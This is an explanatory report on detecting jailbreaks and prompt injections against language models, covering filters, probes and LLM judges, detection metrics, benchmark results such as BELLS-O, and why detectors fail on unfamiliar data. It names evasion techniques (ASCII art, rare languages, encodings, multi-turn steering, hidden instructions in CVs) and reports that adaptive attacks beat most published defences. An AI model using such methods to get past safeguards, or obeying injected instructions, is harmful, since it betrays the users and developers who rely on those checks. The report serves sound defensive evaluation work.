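# How reliably current defences detect jailbreaks and prompt injections

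## What is a detection rate, and what does it leave out?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker can carry them out by getting text to the model, without breaking into the computers that run it. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. Companies that deploy these models rely in part on detectors, which label an input, an output or the model's internal state as an attack or as harmless. The usual measure of a detector is its detection rate, the share of attacks that it flags. This rate is easy to misread because it depends on which attacks the tester chose and does not measure how much harm the detector prevents.

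### The attacks

If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for the full lyrics of copyrighted songs, a user who finds a wording that gets the lyrics out has jailbroken the model. The user is the attacker and is content with the result. The victims are the developer, whose rule has been broken, and anyone the output harms, in this case the songwriter. Developers worry far more about requests for help with weapons or computer intrusion, where members of the public would be the victims.

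Businesses build applications on top of a model by placing their own instructions, the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. A railway might instruct its chatbot to discuss only trains. A passenger commits a direct prompt injection by typing something that makes the chatbot ignore this instruction and write a birthday poem. The attacker is again the user, and the victim is the railway, which pays for the poem.

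An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who may never touch the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The victim is the recruiter, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that the person harmed is in many cases the system's own user. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it reads outside material and acts through tools such as email or a browser, because the attacker can then request actions as well as words.

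The CV trick works because a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands and data apart, but, as David C puts it, nothing inherent in a language model separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's.

Writers do not agree on the terms. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue, Willison objected that the catalogue classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party, which excludes attacks by the user. This disagreement affects detection rates, because tests labelled "prompt injection" can contain quite different inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses one public collection of standalone prompts and another in which the instruction is inside an email or a table. A detector's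 score on the standalone prompts is weak evidence of how well it detects instructions inside emails.

### Where a defence can act

An input filter examines text before the model processes it and blocks whatever it flags. Most filters are small classifiers because they have to be fast enough to run on every message. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that an attacker can exploit this by disguising an instruction in a form that the large model can decode but the small filter cannot.

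An output filter checks the model's answer before anyone receives it. It can judge what the model produced, but it has to wait for the answer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared the same detection models as input and output filters and found that the output filters consistently added more delay.

A probe looks inside the model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind, a linear probe. It multiplies the activations *x* at each of the *n* tokens by learned weights *w*, averages the results, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

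score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x* + *b* )

The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. But a probe is specific to one model. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements a fixed policy and needs access to its model's activations, which outside customers of a closed model do not have.

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether a suspect text is an attack. Judges handle unfamiliar material better than probes, according to Kramár and colleagues, but a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of every exchange. A developer can combine the two by using the probe for clear cases and sending doubtful ones to the judge.

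The remaining defences do not involve detection. Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests and to prioritise the user's instructions over text in a web page. They can also limit what the system may do, so that a fooled model can do little damage. David C recommends giving a model that is reading a stranger's email only the privileges one would give the stranger. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check in ChatGPT when the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

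Filters, probes and judges give verdicts, and a tester can count how many are right. Training and limits on actions don't give verdicts, so testers can measure their effect only by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal against the whole system.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs through a detector, 200 of them attacks and 800 harmless.

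| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (200) | 180 hits | 20 misses |
| Harmless (800) | 40 false alarms | 760 correct passes |

The detection rate, which papers also call recall or the true-positive rate, uses only the top row and is 180 / 200 = 90 percent. The false-positive rate uses only the bottom row and is 40 / 800 = 5 percent. Neither figure means much alone, since a detector could reach a 100 percent detection rate by flagging everything, or a 0 percent false-positive rate by flagging nothing. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. Here it is 94 percent, but a detector that never flagged anything would still score 80 percent, because 800 of the 1,000 inputs are harmless.

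In the example, 180 of the 220 flags, or 82 percent, are real attacks. This share is called precision, and it falls sharply when attacks are as rare as they are in ordinary traffic.

Some inputs fit nowhere in the table because the judge refuses to answer or returns something unreadable. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, generally leaves such cases out of its rates. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors and judges, drops responses without a verdict but counts a block by the model's provider as a flag. Both choices are defensible, but they can give different rates for the same judge.

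### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. A model that outputs only "attack" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust, so its developer has to change the prompt or the model.

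Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold often report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and three harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

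AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. A detector that ranks 90 percent of attacks above every harmless input, and the other 10 percent below all of them, has an AUROC of 0.90 and can catch nine attacks in ten without a false alarm. A detector that ranks 10 percent of harmless inputs above every attack, and the rest below every attack, also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot catch anything until its operator accepts a false-positive rate of 10 percent. That rate makes the second detector useless for a service with millions of harmless messages a day.

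### Detection rate and attack success rate

A detector that flags 90 percent of attacks does not leave 10 percent to succeed. An attack must get past the detector and then also work on the model. For a fixed set of attacks, each tried once, against a system that blocks whatever the detector flags:

attack success rate = (1 − detection rate) × (share of missed attacks that work)

So a detection rate of 90 percent caps the attack success rate at 10 percent on that set, and the true figure could be anywhere below the cap. (An attacker who may try repeatedly does better than this.)

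Wang and colleagues measured both quantities for a range of jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They had another model grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and counted only a 5 as success. Their results for Prompt Guard, an input filter also made by Meta, show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Jailbreaks | Missed by Prompt Guard | Succeeded with Prompt Guard | Succeeded with no filter |
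|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected from users online | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Multi-turn conversations steered by an attacking model | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Average over nine kinds | 59.7% | 16.3% | 23.7% |

Prompt Guard's detection rate was zero on both the Bengali requests and the steered conversations. The model itself resisted most of the Bengali requests, but almost nothing stopped the conversations. A filter can also detect attacks without lowering their success rate. WildGuard, another filter in the same study, flagged about a fifth of the Bengali requests, but the success rate stayed at 4.4 percent, which suggests that the attacks it caught would have failed anyway.

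Whether a detector is better at catching injections that work or ones that fail seems to depend on what it measures. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran 2,000 injections against an open model from the Qwen family, of which 800 worked and 1,200 failed. They then scored several detection methods that read the model's internal state, and two had practically the same overall AUROC, 0.793 for PIShield and 0.794 for Attention Tracker. PIShield, a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present, reached 0.898 on the failed attacks but only 0.637 on the ones that worked. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, reached 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the ones that worked. A buyer who saw only the overall figures would have thought the two methods interchangeable. Biswas, working with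 text classifiers and two small target models, found that missed injections worked about as often as caught ones.

In products, the model's own refusals stop many attacks. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, while filters that classify inputs usually miss fully developed injections. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) breaks down 14,560 test runs of an agent under indirect injection. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4 percent of runs, and in another 21.6 percent the injected text reached the model but the attack did not meet the criterion for even partial success. Attacks fully succeeded in 5.6 percent of runs and achieved partial compliance in 2.0 percent, but these figures depend on the scoring method. A second method put full success at 5.3 percent and partial compliance at 7.3 percent.

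Terms such as "attack success" can mislead. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, defines attack success as getting past the detector, which other papers call a miss, and deliberately leaves out whether anything harmful follows. Waibl and colleagues score detectors on flagging jailbreak attempts whether or not they would work on any model, because they reason that a detector should block anything that might be dangerous. That is a sensible way to test a filter, but the resulting rate includes many prompts that would have done no harm.

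### Four questions to ask of a quoted rate

A detection rate depends on which attacks the tester used. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that detection based on known patterns caught about 92 percent of injections that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, averaged over several benchmarks, and about 37 percent of subtle ones that look like a legitimate request. A tester could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix of attacks.

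A detector's false-positive rate depends on which harmless inputs it is tested on. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it is disguised like a jailbreak, for example a cooking question in a strange encoding. The commercial detector Lakera Guard had nearly the same detection rate on their jailbreak tests (95.3 percent) as on their prompt-injection tests (95.6 percent), which used different harmless inputs. But its false-positive rate was 81.9 percent on the jailbreak tests and 14.4 percent on the prompt-injection tests.

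A detection rate also depends on the detector's threshold, and in particular on whether the tester fixed it in advance. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1 percent of the harmless prompts in one collection would trigger it, and then left it unchanged. Across the other collections and detectors, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1 percent to 97 percent. A tester who resets the threshold for every collection measures a detection rate that an operator cannot reproduce, because the operator does not know which prompts will arrive.

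A detection rate also depends on the kind of attacker, which the figure alone does not show. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks gathered before anyone examines the defence. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, and may know its full design or see only the system's answers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

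## How much do current detectors catch in independent tests?

Static tests let a tester run many detectors on the same inputs, though they cannot show how a detector would hold up against an adaptive attacker. In their June 2026 BELLS-O benchmark, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers this way. The best systems caught about 95 percent of plainly harmful requests. Jailbreaks and prompt injections were harder to detect. The median system caught 76.6 percent of the jailbreaks and 60.5 percent of the injections, and the system that caught the most jailbreaks had a false-positive rate too high for any public service.

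None of the three authors works for a company that sells detectors. By contrast, vendors published some earlier rankings, including one in which the publisher's own products lead most categories.

### The systems and the datasets

About half of the systems are dedicated detectors, which are models trained to recognise harmful content or attacks, such as Lakera Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4. The others are general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Waibl and colleagues gave each general-purpose model the same short prompt, with instructions to judge whether a text was harmful and answer 1 or 0. They turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest setting because these models were already slower than the dedicated detectors, and reasoning would have slowed them further.

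The tests measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, latency (seconds per verdict) and cost. A detector that catches 95 percent of attacks but takes three seconds and costs a dollar per call cannot replace one that catches 90 percent in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent.

To test detection of plain harmful requests, the team assembled 100 prompts in each of 11 categories, from chemical and biological weapons to plagiarism, and added 300 harmless ones. In most categories they wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored model. Two authors approved every prompt, and the team left out borderline cases. A second set of 1,300 requests paired with answers is used to test output filters.

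The jailbreaks come from four collections. For the first, the team took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests from their own set and disguised them with 13 known techniques, including encodings, rare languages and role play, which gave 6,406 prompts. The second, which has 9,069 prompts, uses an attack generator that layers several techniques. The other two, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild, are public. The injections come from two public collections, deepset and Malignant, which together contain 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts. A system's rate on jailbreaks or injections is the unweighted average of its rates on the separate collections.

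### Results on the three tasks

| Task | System | Kind | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | not timed | not timed |
| | Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
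| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 | $1.25 |
| | PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Injections | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | free tier |
| | PIGuard | Dedicated | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
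| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 46.3% | under 1% | 2.03 | $1.25 |

(For jailbreaks and injections, the times and costs are averages over all six attack collections.)

The leading systems caught about 93 to 96 percent of plain harmful requests and harmful answers, and the differences between the best dedicated and the best general systems were within statistical error. An operator can therefore choose between them on speed, and the dedicated detectors were about five times as fast. The weaker systems did much worse, with Google's ShieldGemma 2B catching 18.3 percent of the harmful requests.

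The general models did better overall on jailbreaks because they caught a fairly high share and raised far fewer false alarms. However, they are expensive at scale. At the listed prices, screening a million messages would cost about $940 with GPT-5.4 and $66 with PIGuard.

On injections, two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, led the general models by more than 20 points, and no general model exceeded 69.2 percent. This is partly because Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, and many of the deepset injections ask for something innocuous. A model that correctly judges such an injection harmless is scored as missing it. GPT-5.2 caught 96.0 percent of the Malignant injections but only 36.5 percent of those in deepset. Asking the models about injections instead might narrow the gap, but the team did not try this.

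The wording of the instruction also affected the results on plain requests. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5 percent of prompts correctly with the short instruction and 84.5 percent with a longer one. GPT-5.2 did better with the short instruction.

### Why dedicated detectors raise so many false alarms

BELLS-O counts a disguised harmless request as harmless, so a detector must distinguish requests by their content. Many dedicated detectors appear to react to the disguise instead. PIGuard flagged every request hidden in structured data formats, whether harmful or harmless. For encoded requests, it flagged 79.5 percent of the harmful ones and 79.0 percent of the harmless ones. Such results can indicate that a prompt is unusual, but they give almost no information about its intent. By contrast, the median general model flagged 91.4 percent of the harmful encoded requests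 and 2.1 percent of the harmless ones.

The same weakness makes detectors miss harmful requests that have an ordinary form. Some of the jailbreaks place the request in a list of innocent questions and answers. PIGuard and both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7 percent of these, while the median general model caught about 90 percent.

The false-positive rates on this task overstate what an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because few people encode a cooking question for innocent reasons. A vendor could also fairly argue that a jailbreak detector is meant to flag the disguise. The rates are less precise than they look, too, because the attack generator's 836 harmless prompts are all versions of one sentence and count for a third of each system's average. But Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3 percent of the 300 harmless prompts that had no disguise.

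The median detection rate for jailbreaks written in ASCII art, which draws each letter as a picture made of typed characters, was 11.6 percent. Of the 19 systems tested on jailbreaks, 17 caught less than half of these. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught 90 and 100 percent but also flagged 88 and 100 percent of the harmless ASCII art. Waibl and colleagues did not test why most systems did so poorly. A likely reason is that language models read characters in sequence, while the letters are formed by how the characters are arranged on the page, so the detector cannot read the request or judge its intent. The model under attack may also be unable to read it, in which case many of these misses would do no harm. BELLS-O has no target model, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

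ASCII art also lowers the averages. GPT-5.4 caught 83.4 percent of the team's own jailbreaks, or about 91 percent excluding those that used ASCII art.

### Newer models and false alarms

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related general models and found that moving to the newer or larger model changed false alarms more than it changed the number of attacks caught. False alarms fell in five of the six pairs.

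| Older or smaller → newer or larger | Jailbreaks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 25.6% → 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 86.4% | 15.9% → 12.5% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74.4% → 68.3% | 29.3% → 9.7% |

The exception was gpt-oss, whose larger version caught 88.2 percent against 67.3 percent for the smaller, with more false alarms.

The benchmark does not establish why. One possibility is that the newer models are slower to call anything harmful. A more reluctant judge behaves like a detector with a higher threshold, and loses hits along with false alarms. GPT-5.4 and Ministral 14B fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not, since it kept its detection rate while its false alarms fell by 11 points, so it probably does separate harmless from harmful prompts better than its predecessor. (Many of its remaining false alarms were blocks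 by Anthropic's own safety classifiers. Without those blocks its false-positive rate would be 3.5 percent.)

### How synthetic test data inflated a score

In the first run of the benchmark, Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, caught about 97 percent of the plain harmful requests and scored highest by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues doubted this result because they had generated 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts with an uncensored variant of another Mistral model. They suspected that its wording had statistical regularities that a related model could pick up.

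To test this, they trained an older model from outside the benchmark to turn Mistral's phrasing back into something closer to human phrasing, and had it rewrite the 380 prompts. Ministral 3B's detection rate fell three points, to about 94 percent. That drop is about 33 of the 1,100 prompts, or nearly 9 percent of the rewritten ones. No other system's score changed much, so the rewriting had not just made the prompts harder for every system.

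After the rewriting, Mistral's models had no special advantage on the synthetic prompts. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped to select those prompts, and the two Claude models in the test detected an unusually high share of them. Haiku caught 77.4 percent of the synthetic prompts and 57.8 percent of the rest. The team could not rule out that Haiku had tended to select prompts that Claude models recognise. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on the output set, 96.1 percent, but that lead deserves some caution because the set is entirely synthetic and the team had no human-written answers to check it against.

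### Limits of the benchmark

The jailbreak and injection results come from a single run, while the team ran the plain requests five times. The results are also less precise than the number of prompts suggests. The attack generator's 8,233 harmful prompts are variations on ten requests. Based on the team's estimate of how much such prompts overlap, they carry about as much information as 155 independent prompts.

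The attacks are fixed, so no attacker adapted to any detector. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that a computer optimises against a particular model, and they also left out conversations that turn harmful over several messages. These three omissions probably make the detection rates too favourable as a guide to a determined attacker. The test also excludes agents, real traffic and borderline prompts. The lack of borderline prompts may make the false-positive rates on plain requests too favourable as well.

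A detector's catch rate can also change after a test. GPT-5.2 caught 4.3 percentage points fewer plain harmful requests than it had about six months earlier. The team had requested the same dated version of the model both times and could not identify the reason for the drop.

### Rates reported by developers of new detectors

Three detectors from 2026 have higher reported detection rates than most of the 33 systems in BELLS-O, with few false alarms. The three detectors' own developers ran these tests, and BELLS-O did not include any of them.

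*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of agents that compare each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and with summaries of attack methods from research papers, then check the model's answer. The paper reports 93.9 percent detection with a false positive rate of 1.6 percent. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a detector that writes a short case that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then decides between them. ARBITER caught 96.2 percent of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak with a false positive rate of 7.6 percent.

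The third, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, has a model grade each prompt from 0 to 100 and reads the probabilities that the model gives to each number, instead of the one number it would print. The model grades the prompt once for malice and once for harmlessness. If *m* and *b* are the two average grades, the score is

score = ½*m* + ½(100 − *b*)

and the detector blocks anything above 50. It let through 2.5 percent of jailbreaks, averaged over six kinds of attack, and flagged 1.9 percent of harmless prompts. Both grades are necessary. Without the harmlessness grade, false positives rose to 29.3 percent, and without the malice grade, 48.5 percent of the attacks got through.

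ARBITER's result is the easiest to compare with BELLS-O because both tests use WildJailbreak. GPT-5.4 caught 96.7 percent of the same attacks but flagged 31.0 percent of the harmless prompts, so ARBITER looks like an improvement on this collection. But many of the researchers who made WildJailbreak also produced ARBITER's training data, which may have helped. Islam and colleagues also trained three versions of ARBITER on different datasets and tested each on all three. Detection ranged from 64 to 92 percent and false positives from 2 to 38 percent, and the pairing of version and dataset with the highest detection rate also had the highest false-positive rate.

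GuardrailAgent looks for resemblance to known prompts, which suits it to attacks that reuse a fixed template, and it caught every attack of several such kinds. It caught as few as 70 percent of jailbreaks that another model keeps rewriting until one works. Among the jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from one target model, it caught 88.5 percent. Chang and colleagues chose old, weakly protected target models to make the detector's contribution visible. The detector is slow, taking about ten seconds to check a prompt and its answer.

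Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which resisted about 90 percent of the attacks without any detector. Adding SelfGrader reduced the attack success rate from 10.0 percent to 0.1 percent. SelfGrader did worst on harmful requests in other languages, missing 11.8 percent of them.

For comparison, the researchers in these papers also tested older detectors built by others. They have an interest in beating those detectors, so the figures may be low. On Chang and colleagues' attacks, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 to 73 percent, Prompt Guard 53 to 59 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 33 to 40 percent, depending on the target model. OpenAI's service had caught 74.1 percent of the plain harmful requests in BELLS-O, so disguising a request seems to roughly halve its detection rate. Prompt Guard also averaged about 59 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test, where it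 caught all of the handwritten jailbreaks but none of the requests in other languages.

### Commercial filters

Companies that rent models through a cloud platform often rely on the platform's own filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large platforms without naming them. The study is independent of those platforms, but Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI security products. The study is also old, as the team finished testing before 10 March 2025.

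The team set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had already worked in earlier research.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3's detection rate was one percentage point higher than Platform 2's, but it raised about twenty times as many false alarms. It wrongly blocked 131 prompts, including 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review code. No platform's output filters blocked more than two harmful answers, largely because the model had often refused, leaving nothing to block. When the model did produce harmful content, the filters sometimes missed it.

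BELLS-O tested named products more recently, but on plain requests. Lakera Guard caught 89.6 percent and OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1 percent. In a single run, Microsoft's Azure text filter caught 52.9 percent overall and 7 percent of the requests about computer intrusion.

### What "60 to 80 percent" describes

The origin of the common claim that current defences detect 60 to 80 percent of attacks is unclear, and none of the studies above reports it as a finding. However, it would be a fair description of some of the results in BELLS-O.

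| Task | Systems tested | Below 60% | 60 to 80% | Above 80% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 89.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 19 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 76.6% |
| Injections | 19 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 60.5% |

The range applies to mid-ranking detectors tested on publicly known jailbreaks and injections, in a static test with one attempt per attack. For jailbreaks, it also applies only if users can tolerate false alarms, because the nine systems in the range flagged between 6.1 and 58.5 percent of the disguised harmless prompts. For injections, the eight systems in the range flagged from under 1 to about 13 percent of harmless prompts.

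The summary is too low for plain harmful requests, where most systems catch more than 80 percent, and for the best system on each task. An operator who used PIGuard against injections like those in the two public collections could expect to catch about 92 percent of them with hardly any false alarms, but that figure doesn't predict how well PIGuard would detect attacks adapted to it. The summary is too high for ASCII art, for small detectors facing unfamiliar disguises, and for injections containing innocuous instructions. On deepset, every system except PIGuard and Lakera Guard caught at most half of the attacks.

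Some figures inside the range are averages of results that lie well outside it. GPT-5.2's rate on injections is 66 percent, the average of 36.5 percent on one collection and 96.0 percent on the other. The three cloud platforms in Unit 42's study blocked 79 percent of jailbreaks on average, but one blocked about half and the other two more than 90 percent.

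## Why do detectors miss attacks from sources they were not trained on?

PIGuard caught about 92 percent of the injections in BELLS-O. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran PIGuard on two other benchmarks, each time setting the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the harmless inputs. It caught 95.1 percent of the injections in BIPIA, which inserts instructions into emails, tables and code, but 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo, where the instructions sit in the results an agent gets back from its tools.

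Detectors often miss attacks in text from a new source, even when the attacks are old and well known. The best-supported explanation is that a detector learns to recognise the kind of text in its training data, either in addition to the attack or instead of it. Many published tests cannot reveal this because their test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

### What a classifier can learn from a random split

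Researchers usually pool several public datasets, set aside a random share of the prompts for testing and train on the rest. Suppose the pool has 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 jailbreaks from a web forum, and the researchers set aside 400 prompts. During training, the classifier puts weight on whatever separates the two labels. Nearly every email has a subject line and no jailbreak does, so the classifier can fit the training data almost perfectly by treating only prompts with a subject line as harmless. This rule works just as well on the 400 test prompts because they come from the same two sources. The researchers therefore report an accuracy close to 100 percent, but the detector will miss injections in emails that have subject lines.

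The rule works because each dataset in the example has only one label, so recognising the dataset gives the answer. Many real datasets also have only one label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets with 105,000 samples, and treated them as 17 in most tests because two share a system prompt. Six of the 17 contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. One of the attack-only datasets, Mosscap, comes from a contest in which players tried to extract a password. All 10,114 of its prompts follow the same system prompt, including the same password, so a classifier could label every one correctly without using the player's message.

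A dataset with both labels gives less away, but its attacks may still share a template or a topic that attacks elsewhere lack.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The first test was ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pool into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.996.

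Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead keeps every prompt from one dataset out of training. For each dataset D*ᵢ* in the pool:

LODO*ᵢ* = Metric( *f*₋ᵢ , D*ᵢ* )

Here *f*₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except D*ᵢ*, and Metric is a measure of its performance on D*ᵢ*, such as accuracy. The tester repeats this for each dataset, so 17 datasets need 17 classifiers. AUROC requires both attacks and harmless prompts, and 11 of the datasets don't contain both, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds before computing it.

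The pooled AUROC was 0.912, meaning that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 8.8 percent of pairs, up from 0.4 percent. Across four models from three families, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from cross-validation scores that were all above 0.99.

Some of the fall may come from pooling scores across rounds, because each round uses a different classifier. If one classifier generally gives lower scores than the others, the attacks it scores will rank below harmless prompts from other rounds. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This variation is still a problem for an operator, who has to use one threshold for everything.

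Accuracy also fell on single datasets, where the pooling problem does not arise. On jayavibhav, a large collection of injections, the probe's accuracy was 94.5 percent when it had trained on other prompts from the collection and 69.1 percent when it had not. On SafeGuard, another collection, accuracy hardly changed (97.9 to 96.7 percent). Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, so single-label datasets do not explain the whole drop. Failures also depended on the underlying model. The Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

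Bad labels explain some of the errors. Fomin counted every prompt in the Mosscap dataset as an attack. HiddenLayer, a security company that develops its own detector, reviewed many of the same datasets and reports that Mosscap mixes malicious and harmless prompts. But accuracy also fell from 95.8 to 77.8 percent on Qualifire, a dataset whose labels HiddenLayer considers fairly clean.

Detectors that read text also miss more attacks from unfamiliar sources. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on three public datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 74 percent of the attacks in test prompts from those datasets, but only 34 percent when both the attacks and the harmless prompts came from other sources. They trained it on only 694 prompts, which probably made the drop larger.

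More varied training data helps detectors handle prompts from new sources. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a small detector whose first version scored well on its own data but had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.46 on prompts from a dataset it had not seen. They added training data with more languages and more kinds of attack, and the F1 on held-out prompts rose to 0.87 with the same architecture.

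Even so, the final version of GuardNet did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Its F1 was 0.92 on the team's own 50 prompts and 0.714 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using the best threshold for each set. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmless, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.667. GuardNet did little better, and it flagged 53 percent of the harmless prompts.

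### What the probes had learned

Fomin tested how easily a classifier can tell which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier was right for 96.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 5.6 percent for guessing. It used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, ideally one for each concept. With the raw activations that the main probe used, it was right for 89.1 percent.

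This makes shortcuts possible but does not prove that the probe used them. To look for features that depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weight *w* of each feature *j* in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

retention*ⱼ* = min over *i* of ( *wⱼ* without D*ᵢ* / *wⱼ* )

A feature that reflects attacks in general should keep most of its weight when a dataset is left out, so its retention should be near 1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below one half, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features met this definition. One of them kept only 3 percent of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Other reasonable cut-offs give between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

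Removing the 14 features lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or label counted in training, and none of these improved accuracy on unseen datasets. Training the probe against a second classifier that predicts the dataset added 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Deleting the shortcut features of another model, Gemma-3-27B, added 0.7 points.

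The remaining remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

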